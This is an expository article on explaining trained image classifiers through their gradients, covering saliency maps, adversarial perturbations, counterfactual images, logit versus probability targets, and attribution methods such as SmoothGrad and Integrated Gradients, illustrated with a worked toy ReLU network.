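# Explaining a Trained Neural Network with Its Gradients: Saliency Maps, Adversarial Perturbations and Counterfactual Images

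## The gradient of a trained network and its three uses

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a list of classes, such as "ostrich" or "reflex camera". Many modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings are learned from labelled examples. No programmer wrote the rule that the network applies, and it has far too many settings for anyone to work out the rule by reading them. Researchers therefore probe the trained network, often using its gradient, which gives the rate at which a chosen output changes as each input value changes. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) describe explaining an output score by a direction in input space, typically the gradient, as a dominant paradigm in the field.

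People use the gradient in three ways. They display it as a picture of what mattered to the output, follow it a short way to find a tiny change to the input image that alters the output, or follow it while keeping the image realistic to see what a different answer would have required.

### A trained classifier as a fixed function

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, becomes a list of 150,528 numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples, often more than a million photographs. After training, the weights are fixed, so the network is a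 mathematical function that always produces the same output for the same image.

The last layer produces one raw score per class, called the logit. Softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities. The probability of class c is exp(logit of c) divided by the sum of exp(logit) over all classes, so the class with the largest logit gets the largest probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so comparing two classes requires only the margin, the logit of one minus the logit of the other. The two classes tie where the margin is zero, and the decision between them changes there.

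A network small enough to work through by hand shows all of this. It has three input values, x1, x2 and x3, two intermediate values (hidden units) and two classes, A and B:

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 + x3 − 1)

logit A = 3·h1, logit B = 2·h2

The function max(0, ·), known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero. It is one of the most common nonlinear functions in real networks. Two inputs, P and Q, differ only in x3.

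| | P = (1, 0.5, 2) | Q = (1, 0.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| h2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| logit A | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| logit B | 3 | 0 |
| margin A − B | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| softmax probability of A | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| gradient of the margin | (6, −5, −2) | (6, −3, 0) |

### Backpropagation to the input

The last row of the table comes from applying the chain rule from the output backwards. The margin rises by 3 when h1 rises by 1, and falls by 2 when h2 rises by 1. At P both hidden units are above zero, so small changes pass through them unchanged. Since h1 rises by 2 when x1 rises by 1, and falls by 1 when x2 rises by 1, the path through h1 contributes 3·(2, −1, 0) = (6, −3, 0). The path through h2 contributes −2·(0, 1, 1) = (0, −2, −2). The sum, (6, −5, −2), is the vector of partial derivatives called the input gradient of the margin. At Q the sum inside h2 is −0.3. ReLU turns it into zero, and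 the output stays zero when the input changes slightly, so the path through h2 contributes nothing.

This backward sweep is backpropagation, which is also used in training. It can compute derivatives with respect to the weights as well as the inputs. At P, the margin changes by 1.5 for each unit change in the weight 3 in logit A, because that weight multiplies h1 = 1.5. Training would use this derivative to adjust the weight, whereas an explanation method keeps the weight fixed and continues the sweep back to x to compute the derivatives with respect to the inputs.

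Working backwards makes the method practical. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) states that differentiating m outputs with respect to n inputs takes as much computation as m·c runs of the function in the backward direction and n·c runs in the forward direction, where c is below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. For one logit and 150,528 pixel values, the backward direction takes the equivalent of a few runs of the network, while the forward direction takes hundreds of thousands. The backward direction needs more memory, because the program has to keep the intermediate values of the forward run. *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) gives the same reason for using the backward direction in training, where one error score depends on a great many weights.

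Each output has its own gradient. The Jacobian stacks these gradients as rows, forming a matrix of the partial derivatives of several outputs with respect to several inputs or activations. At P, the row for logit A is (6, −3, 0) and the row for logit B is (0, 2, 2). The margin's gradient is A's row minus B's.

### How far the gradient reaches

A gradient describes a function near one point. The first-order Taylor approximation puts this into a formula:

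f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ

Here δ is the change to the input, g is the gradient at x, and g·δ is the sum of the partial derivatives, each multiplied by the change in its input value. If we start at P, lower x1 by 0.1 and raise x2 by 0.1, the formula predicts a margin of 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.4. Running the network on (0.9, 0.6, 2) gives exactly 0.4.

The match is exact because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no hidden unit switches between zero and positive, the network is one linear formula and its gradient does not change. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) shows how to compute a radius around an input within which this is certain. For each hidden unit, the size of its sum before ReLU is divided by the length of that sum's gradient with respect to the input, and the radius is the smallest result. For the small network, it is 0.67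 at P and 0.21 at Q. "Local" here means within this radius, where the gradient fully describes how the output changes, which is not guaranteed farther out.

Q shows what can go wrong outside the linear region. The gradient at Q is zero in x3, so the Taylor formula predicts that changing x3 has no effect. In fact, h2 becomes active once x3 passes 0.5. The margin then falls by 2 for each further unit of x3 and reaches zero at x3 = 2.75. At x3 = 3.2 the margin is −0.9, and the network assigns the input to class B. The zero in the gradient is correct at Q, but it does not mean that the network ignores x3.

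Real networks have far more pieces than this one. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) cites experiments in which the number of linear pieces in trained networks typically grew as a polynomial in the number of ReLU units, whose degree is the number of input values. Lee and colleagues note that the derivatives of deep networks are in general unstable, so slightly changing an image can change the gradient considerably. A network's output can also be nearly constant around an input that it classifies confidently, and an important input value then has a tiny derivative. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call this saturation in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) and found it to be widespread.

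Some methods replace the gradient with a related quantity, the pullback. Most layers of a network can be written as a linear map whose coefficients depend on the input. The pullback carries an output direction back to the input through this map and treats the coefficients as fixed, whereas the gradient also includes terms for how the coefficients change. Satkiewicz and colleagues note that the two are equal for ReLU, where the coefficients are constant within each piece. They are therefore equal in the small network at P and Q, but they differ in networks with smoother nonlinear functions or with attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weights the parts of its input against each other.

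### Displaying the gradient

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed using the gradient of the predicted class probability as an "explanation vector" for a single case. The sign of each entry shows whether the probability rises or falls as that feature increases, and the absolute value shows how strong the influence is. Earlier methods mostly ranked features for a whole data set, which hides that a feature can matter for one case and be irrelevant to another.

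Four years later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to a deep image network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In a linear model, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. They therefore proposed replacing the network with its first-order Taylor approximation at a given image and treating the gradient as the weights of that linear model. The gradient can be computed in one backward pass. To make a saliency map, they took the gradient's absolute value, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and displayed the result as an image.

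For P, this recipe gives 6, 5 and 2, so x1 would be brightest. The recipe discards the signs, so the result doesn't show that x1 favours class A while x2 and x3 count against it.

An attribution gives each input value a score meant to express how much it mattered to the output, and a saliency map is one way to present these scores. Many attribution methods measure contributions against a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. If the baseline is (0, 0, 0), where the small network's margin is 0, such a method would divide the difference of 1.5 between the margin at P and the margin at the baseline among x1, x2 and x3. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of dividing this difference rests on assumptions, including the choice of baseline, and that a map means little to a reader who does not know them.

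### Following the gradient

One can also move along the gradient. From P, the shortest route to a tie between A and B runs directly against the gradient and is 0.19 long. It ends at about (0.86, 0.62, 2.05), and any step further makes the answer B. The distance is well within the radius of 0.67, so the calculation is exact.

In images, such a step can be too small to see. In 2013, researchers found that carefully chosen changes this small to a test image could alter a network's prediction almost at will, even though the network classified ordinary images well. They found the changes by keeping the network fixed and optimising the input to maximise the prediction error. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that alters the network's output but not the label a person would give. It exposes a real property of the network, but a person who looks at the altered image learns nothing about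 what separates the two classes.

A counterfactual image has to be believable, but almost every possible grid of pixel values looks like static. The usual hypothesis is that photographs of real things lie on or near a data manifold, a structured set with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) built a data set of handwritten digits with a known manifold. Each image has 1,024 pixels, but all the images lie on a 10-dimensional surface. At each image, the directions that stay close to the surface make up its tangent space. The part of a random direction that lies in the tangent space is only about a tenth as long as the whole, so a random change to a digit nearly always leads off the manifold. On every data set they tried, the gradients of their trained networks lay more in the tangent space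 than random directions did, but a good part of each gradient still pointed away from natural images.

Suppose, for illustration, that natural inputs to the small network always have x2 equal to half of x1, as P and Q do. Moving along the gradient (6, −5, −2) breaks this rule. The closest direction that keeps to the rule is (2.8, 1.4, −2), and moving against it reaches the tie at about (0.70, 0.35, 2.22). This route is 0.40 long, more than twice the length of the unrestricted one, and it lowers x2, whereas the unrestricted route raised it. The network ties at both end points, but they would lead to opposite advice about x2.

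When the restricted search succeeds on a picture, it produces a counterfactual image, a realistic, minimally changed version that the model assigns to another class. In a forerunner of this method, Baehrens and colleagues moved small scans of handwritten twos and eights in equal steps along the explanation vector towards the other class. Some twos gained the strokes that an eight needs. Other digits never reached the other class, and the procedure did nothing to keep the intermediate images realistic. Simonyan and colleagues also changed pixels while keeping the weights fixed, but they started from a blank image and raised a class score under a penalty on large pixel values. The resulting images depict a class in general, with several aspects of it jumbled together.

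How natural an image looks after being changed along the gradient depends partly on the network. A robust model is trained so that small changes to its input have little effect on its output. Bordt and colleagues found that this training brought gradients closer to the data manifold on all their data sets. Researchers call a gradient perceptually aligned when its visible structure resembles the features a person associates with the class.

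### What "post hoc" and "without retraining" exclude

A post hoc method explains a network that has already been trained. The term excludes models designed from the start to be readable, such as short decision trees. Some critics prefer such models because they find the explanations more trustworthy. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same checking as any other explanation.

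"Without retraining" is the stricter condition, because it requires the weights to stay unchanged. It excludes methods that measure a feature's importance by removing the feature and training again, since the second model may have learned to rely on something else. It also excludes the remedy of Lee and colleagues, who add a term to the training objective to enlarge the regions of constant gradient. Computing a gradient for a network trained that way, or for a robust model, is still post hoc, but the resulting map explains the new network, so a clear map from a robust model isn't evidence of how an ordinary model with the same accuracy reaches its answers.

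A method can alter the backward pass and still meet the condition. Several methods, including the pullback, change how the signal travels from output to input but leave the forward computation unchanged. The network's outputs stay the same, though the values computed by the backward pass may no longer be its derivatives.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people without being right about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. For a gradient method, faithfulness means how well the explanation matches the model's behavior.

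Baehrens and colleagues argue that their gradient vectors are faithful because they are exact derivatives of the model itself. This is right for questions about small changes, but the same gradients can mislead when people use them to answer larger questions. A viewer who expects x3 to be irrelevant will find the zero at Q plausible, even though the network does use x3. Conversely, a speckled map that looks like noise to a person may be an accurate record of a jagged function.

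Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking whether the explanation helps its users make better decisions does not work either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could be worse than none in a courtroom, where a judge might take it for the actual grounds of a prediction about reoffending.

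Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no method will be faithful on every input, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because each test is a proxy with its own assumptions and the results can differ between models and tasks.

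## Choosing the output to differentiate

A classifier has many outputs, and a gradient method must differentiate one of them. In early work, Baehrens and colleagues differentiated a predicted probability, whereas Simonyan and colleagues differentiated a single logit. Software often selects the output without notifying the user. Classifiers in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, usually output logits and leave softmax to a later step, so a tool designed to explain the probability may explain the logit instead. In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Wang and Wang pointed out this mix-up in popular explanation packages and argued that it can spoil both the use and the evaluation of explanations.

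### Four candidates on the small network

The output to differentiate is usually one logit, the margin between two classes, the probability of one class, or the loss, which is the error score that training reduces. A classifier's loss is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. The gradients for the small network are as follows.

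| Output | Question it suits | Gradient at P | Gradient at Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| logit A | What raises A's raw score? | (6, −3, 0) | (6, −3, 0) |
| margin A − B | What favours A over B? | (6, −5, −2) | (6, −3, 0) |
| probability of A | What raises the confidence in A? | (0.89, −0.75, −0.30) | (0.065, −0.033, 0) |
| loss, label A | What makes the error worse if A is right? | (−1.09, 0.91, 0.36) | (−0.066, 0.033, 0) |
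| loss, label B | What makes the error worse if B is right? | (4.91, −4.09, −1.64) | (5.93, −2.97, 0) |

At P, x3 has no effect on logit A, so a map of that logit leaves x3 black. But raising x3 also raises logit B, which makes A less likely relative to B. This effect appears in the gradient only when the chosen output involves both classes.

The same gap appears with images. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, give the toy example of a network that recognises a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. The answer to "Why spoonbill?" highlights the head and body, but flamingos have the same body shape and colour. The answer to "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" highlights the neck, which lacks a flamingo's S-shape.

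With two classes, the probability of A depends on the margin m alone: p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). The derivative of this function is p(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

gradient of p = p(1 − p) · gradient of m

The factor is about 0.149 at P and 0.011 at Q, so the probability gradient is tiny at Q, even though the margin gradient is nearly as long there as at P. Because of this saturation, a reader who compared the two raw maps might wrongly conclude that x1 hardly matters at Q.

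The loss gradient is also a multiple of the margin gradient. If the label is A, the factor is −(1 − p), which again shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. If the label is B, the factor is p, which grows instead. Since programs usually rescale a map before displaying it, all the two-class maps look alike apart from sign, except the map of the single logit.

### More than two classes

With more classes, the probability gradient mixes several margins. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how a derivative passes back through softmax, and their result can be rearranged as

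gradient of p(A) = p(A) · Σ p(k) · (gradient of logit A − gradient of logit k)

where the sum runs over every other class k. Each bracket is the gradient of a margin, and likelier rivals count for more. If B has probability 0.2 and C has 0.1, the margin over B gets twice the weight of the margin over C. Anything that raises all the logits equally drops out.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proves the same formula for the heatmaps of Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the activations and gradients of a late layer. In one example, a photograph shows a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The heatmap for the "tiger cat" logit also highlights the dog, but the heatmap for the probability does not, because the formula subtracts the dog's map.

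The opposite happened with another of Cai's images, a picture of an axolotl that an 18-layer network classified correctly with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The logit heatmap highlighted the animal, but the probability heatmap did not. Cai attributes this to the vanishing gradient. Rescaling the map would remove a small common factor, but rounding may cause errors that rescaling can't correct. In 32-bit arithmetic, which most networks use, such a probability rounds to exactly 1, and the computed gradient then loses the term for the target class's own logit. To fix the problem, Cai differentiates the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability.

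Another option is to remove the shrinking factor by dividing the probability gradient by p(1 − p). This leaves the gradient of logit A minus a weighted average of the other logit gradients, where each class's weight is its share of the remaining probability. Wang and Wang call this the weighted contrast. It is the gradient of the log-odds of A, log(p/(1 − p)), which equals logit A minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over the other classes. Computing the log-odds from the logits avoids calculating 1 − p, and the resulting gradient does not shrink as confidence rises. With two classes, the log-odds is the margin.

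### Adding the same function to every logit

A single logit has a deeper defect than leaving out the rivals. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider a second network that adds the same function g(x) to every logit of the first. Its probability for class c is

exp(logit c + g) / Σ exp(logit k + g) = exp(g) · exp(logit c) / (exp(g) · Σ exp(logit k))

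The factor exp(g) cancels, so both networks give the same probabilities and the same loss on every input. But each logit's gradient has changed by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

In the small network, adding g = 10·x3 to both logits raises them at P from 4.5 and 3 to 24.5 and 23. The margin is still 1.5, and A still has probability 0.82. But the gradient of logit A changes from (6, −3, 0) to (6, −3, 10), so x3, which was invisible on the map, is now its brightest entry. Logit B's gradient is now (0, 2, 12), and subtracting it from A's still gives (6, −5, −2). If g is instead minus logit A, then logit A is zero everywhere and its map is blank, although the classifier has not changed. A suitable g can give any one logit any gradient, but it can't set all the gradients independently, since the differences between them stay fixed.

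These altered gradients are correct derivatives of the altered logits, but they have no fixed relation to the decision, which depends only on differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that an individual logit and its gradient mean nothing on their own, and they advise practitioners to avoid tools built on them. They then try to explain why logit maps of ordinary networks look sensible by reading the logits as an implicit model of how images of each class are distributed. Cai's sum has the same problem because it contains a bare logit, so adding 10·x3 moves its entry for x3 at P from −0.4 to 9.6.

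Adding the shared function g does not affect the gradients of the probabilities or the loss, but other changes to the model can. Srinivas and Fleuret also add a fine ripple, ε·sin(m·x), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, while the slope of the ripple reaches 10. This result is weaker than the first because the two models are only nearly the same and the modified one has to be extremely jagged, whereas g can be perfectly smooth and does not change the output probabilities at all.

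### The demonstration on VGG19

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such an alteration to VGG19, a standard image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network's last pooling layer holds a grid of activations in many channels. They summed the activations at the upper left grid position over all channels, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit, which required no retraining.

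They then made Grad-CAM heatmaps for a soccer ball, the class "maze" and a dog. In the original network, the maps for the ball and the dog highlighted the object, and the "maze" map highlighted lines drawn on grass. In the altered network, the maps computed from logits moved to the upper left corner of the picture regardless of the class, while the maps computed from probabilities stayed the same. Three examples are enough here because the algebra guarantees the result, and the pictures only show how large the effect can be.

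More training would not repair the altered network, because the loss does not depend on the added term and so produces no error signal to correct it. Lerma and Lucas warn that anyone with access to a model repository could sabotage it by swapping in a network whose predictions pass every test but whose explanations are nonsense. They also think ordinary training could conceivably produce a similar network by accident. They give no example, so the size of the shared part in networks that nobody has tampered with still has to be measured.

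### Logits against probabilities in measurements

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated Wang and Wang's experiments with new code. One experiment changed the pixels of ImageNet pictures by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, following the sign of a gradient. It compared gradients of four outputs, namely the plain logit, the weighted contrast, the margin over the strongest rival, and the logit minus the plain average of all the others. Across nine networks, the weighted contrast and the margin raised the target's probability and the accuracy, while the other two mainly raised the logit. With 1,000 classes, subtracting the plain average gives each rival so little weight that the result hardly differs from the logit alone.

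A second experiment used photographs of birds for which the runner-up class had a probability above 0.1. On average, the runner-up had 0.288 of the top two classes' combined probability. Eriksson and colleagues kept the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favourable to the runner-up and blurred the rest. The runner-up's share rose to 0.461 with the logit maps and to 0.759 with the probability maps. On images with a weaker runner-up, the favourable regions from both kinds of map worked about equally well. The reviewers call the main result unsurprising, because a gradient of the probability should do well in a test that measures the probability.

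Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) made a more independent comparison in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They trained networks to react to a planted trigger, so they knew which pixels caused the prediction, and tested nine attribution methods on three image collections. Grad-CAM methods tended to do better with probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path from a baseline did better with logits. Plain gradient methods sometimes did better with one and sometimes with the other, although logits helped both them and the path methods locate the trigger.

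Lerma and Lucas recommend nearly the reverse. They would generally use probabilities, but allow logits for Grad-CAM because its probability gradients can vanish. They argue that path methods can safely use probabilities because they collect gradients at many points. Their advice rests on algebra and a few sample maps, while Yang and colleagues have measurements, though from networks with an unusually strong artificial cue. The success of logits in the benchmark suggests that the shared function was too small in these networks to obscure the trigger, so it doesn't refute the argument about shared functions.

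Yang and colleagues also found that the choice of output mattered less as the number of classes grew, and they attribute this to softmax. Their three datasets also differ in image size and content, so the number of classes may not be the only reason.

### Asking why A rather than B

For a contrastive question, the sensible default is to differentiate the margin, logit A minus logit B. Adding the same function to both logits does not change the margin, and high confidence does not shrink its gradient. The subtraction has to come before any step that discards signs. At P, the absolute logit gradients are (6, 3, 0) and (0, 2, 2). Subtracting them gives (6, 1, −2), whereas the margin's map is (6, 5, 2). Wang and Wang drop the final ReLU from Grad-CAM for the same reason, since it would remove the negative regions, which support the other class.

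*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) produces contrastive maps without changing the input image. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) describe the procedure as backpropagating the loss between the predicted class and a chosen contrast class to the last convolutional layer. If that loss is the cross-entropy with B as the label, its gradient approaches the margin gradient as the network becomes certain of A, as the last row of the table shows at Q.

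The margin covers only one rival at a time, and a prediction among 1,000 classes has 999 margins. Obtaining them all by subtraction takes one backward pass per logit, or 1,000 passes for one picture, and nobody will look at 999 maps. The log-odds needs a single pass and covers every rival, but it merges them. A pixel that favours A over B and counts against A relative to C can come out as zero, and the map does not show which rival a bright region relates to.

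In practice a few margins are usually enough, one for each rival class with an appreciable probability. When the network has made a mistake, the correct class also needs a margin, however low its probability. Eriksson and colleagues also suggest using contrastive maps in this way.

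## Turning gradients into maps of important pixels

The simplest map of important pixels uses the entries of the input gradient as its scores. Other methods average the entries over several inputs, multiply them by the input values, or do both. All the methods below use true derivatives of the unaltered network. The worked examples use the margin A − B of the small network.

### Sensitivity and contribution

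The importance of an input value can mean either the output's sensitivity to it or its contribution to the output. Sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes as that value changes. Contribution is the value's share of the difference between the actual output and the output at a baseline. In a linear model with output w1·x1 + w2·x2, the sensitivity to x1 is w1, and the contribution of x1 against a baseline of zero is w1·x1.

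In a network the two differ further, because the derivatives can change on the way from the baseline to the input. For P = (1, 0.5, 2) and the baseline (0, 0, 0), three methods give these scores:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input gradient | 6 | −5 | −2 | −1 |
| gradient times input | 6 | −2.5 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | −2.1 | −2.4 | 1.5 |

The margin is 1.5 at P and 0 at the baseline, so the contributions should sum to 1.5, which only the last row does. The first row's sum has no meaning because sensitivities are not parts of a total. The rows also rank the inputs differently. The derivative for x3 is the smallest of the three, but x3 counts for more than x2 in the last row because the value of x3 is four times that of x2. The first row is useful for choosing which input to nudge, and the last for explaining how the margin came to be 1.5 instead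 of 0.

### Raw saliency and saturation

Simonyan and colleagues introduced raw saliency, which scores each input value by |∂f/∂xi| and takes one backward pass. They read the score as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the output most, and they expected those pixels to lie on the object, which they do to some extent. The team used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest and had an error rate of 46.4%, although their network was trained without labelled locations. The winner, which was trained on locations, had an error rate of 29.9%.

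The typical failure of raw saliency is saturation. Where the output is flat around an input, an important value can have a derivative of zero, as x3 does at Q.

Sundararajan and colleagues (2016) showed the effect on a photograph that GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier, labelled "reflex camera" with probability 0.994. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.997, so the classification did not depend on them. The researchers then took thirty random ImageNet photographs and raised the brightness of each from black to its normal level. The probability of the top class flattened out in every case, for most images at about 20% of normal brightness. The logits flattened too, so differentiating a logit instead of a probability does not remove the problem.

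Raw saliency maps are also speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed an image into another that looked the same to a person, and recorded the derivatives for one pixel's three colour values along the way. The derivatives swung sharply, although the predicted class stayed correct throughout. Even if the speckle accurately reflects the function the network computes, a derivative that changes so fast reveals little about how slightly larger changes to the image would affect the output.

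### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + ε)

Each ε is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the method requires n backward passes. The team got the best-looking maps when σ was 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the maps consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They judged this by eye because they had no ground truth, so the comparison is better evidence that the maps look plausible than that they are faithful to the network.

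SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a different function, the mean of f(x + ε) over all possible noise, because averaging the gradients gives the same result as taking the gradient of the average. At Q = (1, 0.5, 0.2), where the plain gradient is (6, −3, 0), noise with σ = 0.2 switches h2 on in about 14% of the noisy copies. SmoothGrad then gives (6.0, −3.3, −0.3), so x3 appears on the map. The averaged function equals 4.46 at Q, where the network's output is 4.5, and it bends smoothly where the network has sharp corners.

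SmoothGrad therefore explains a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction. It captures the influence that x3 has just beyond the linear region around Q, but it no longer accurately describes the effect of very small changes at Q itself. The noise level σ determines the balance between the two. With σ = 0.05, h2 stays off in practically every copy and the score for x3 remains zero, so a little noise does not solve the saturation problem. With σ = 1, the noise also switches h1 off in a quarter of the copies, and the result becomes (4.5, −3.1, −0.8).

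Adding noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. A completely black pixel, for example, falls below black in half of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values, and reports a proportion of up to 12.62% for this extra noise.

Some versions of SmoothGrad average the absolute derivatives instead of the signed ones. A pixel whose derivative is +5 in half of the noisy copies and −5 in the other half gets 0 from the signed average and 5 from the absolute one. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with absolute values, but they note that only the signed average is the gradient of a smoothed model.

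### Gradient times input

The way to estimate each input's contribution with the least computation is to multiply its derivative by its value, xi · ∂f/∂xi, which takes one backward pass. For a linear model without a constant term, these products sum to the output. For the small network at P, A leads by 1.5, but the products sum to −0.5, which would suggest that B leads.

The missing amount is a constant. In the linear piece around P, the margin is

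6·x1 − 5·x2 − 2·x3 + 2

and the products leave out the final 2. It comes from the −1 inside h2, which the margin multiplies by −2. A method called FullGrad adds such constants, known as biases, back into the account. Gradient times input also inherits saturation, since a derivative of zero stays zero after the multiplication.

Multiplying the gradient by the image often makes a map look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness can come from the photograph. If the image contains a black and white edge, the product can show that edge even if the gradient doesn't. A viewer may then take the outline of an object as evidence that the network relied on it.

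### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, set out Integrated Gradients as a method of measuring contributions that avoids both the missing constant and the flat region. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies by the distance that each input value has travelled:

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

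On the line from (0, 0, 0) to P, the sum inside h2 is 2.5α − 1, so h2 is inactive for the first 40% of the path and active for the last 60%. The gradient is (6, −3, 0) in the first part and (6, −5, −2) in the second, so the average is (6, −4.2, −1.2). Multiplying this by P's values gives (6, −2.1, −2.4). Gradient times input calculated the attributions for x2 and x3 as if h2 had been active along the whole path.

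The scores must sum to the difference between f(x) and f(x′), a property called completeness. To prove it, let F(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)), so that F(0) = f(x′) and F(1) = f(x). By the chain rule,

F′(α) = Σ (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi

where the derivatives are those at x′ + α(x − x′). Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. In a ReLU network the derivatives jump where the line passes from one linear piece to the next, but isolated points do not affect an integral.

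A program approximates the integral with a sum over m points on the line, which takes m backward passes. With m = 1 and a baseline of zero, the method reduces to gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding steps if it is off. For the small network, one step gives a total of −0.5, four give 0.75 and five happen to give exactly 1.5. The total can be correct even if individual scores have errors that cancel out or the baseline is unsuitable.

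The straight line also has a drawback. With a black baseline, it passes through dimmed copies of the photograph. GoogLeNet's output rose mostly below 20% of full brightness, so the scores come largely from gradients at images far darker than the one being explained. In the camera example, those gradients did highlight the camera. But few training photographs are that dark, and training does little to determine how a network behaves on images unlike its training data.

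### Properties that an attribution should have

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a badly behaved model from a badly behaved attribution method. They therefore set out axioms, requirements whose fulfillment can be checked by mathematics alone.

One of these axioms, sensitivity (a), is about contributions despite its name. If the input and the baseline differ in a single value and their outputs differ, that value must get a nonzero score. For example, the input Q and the baseline P differ only in x3. The margin rises from 1.5 at P to 4.5 at Q, but the derivative for x3 at Q is zero, so the gradient violates the axiom. Integrated Gradients gives x3 a score of 3, because completeness requires the whole difference to go to the only value that changed.

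Sensitivity (b), also called the dummy axiom, requires a score of zero for any input value that the function does not depend on. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two functions to be the same weighted sum of the two functions' scores. At P, Integrated Gradients gives (6, −1.5, 0) for logit A and (0, 0.6, 2.4) for logit B, so by linearity, subtracting the second from the first gives the scores for the margin.

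Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions, even if they compute it differently. Derivatives satisfy it because they depend only on the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad as satisfying the axiom, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which replace the derivative with other backward rules, as violating it. The axiom still allows attributions to change when the same function is added to every logit, because each altered logit is a different function.

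Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey compares attribution methods by which axioms they satisfy. The table gives the survey's conclusions for the methods that use the true gradient, including Expected Gradients and GradientSHAP, which average Integrated Gradients over many baselines.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity (a) | Sensitivity (b) | Implementation invariance | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
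| Raw saliency | no | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| Gradient times input | in special cases | in special cases | yes | yes | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | no | no | yes | yes | one per noisy copy |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | one per step |
| Expected Gradients, GradientSHAP | yes | yes | yes | yes | one per random draw |

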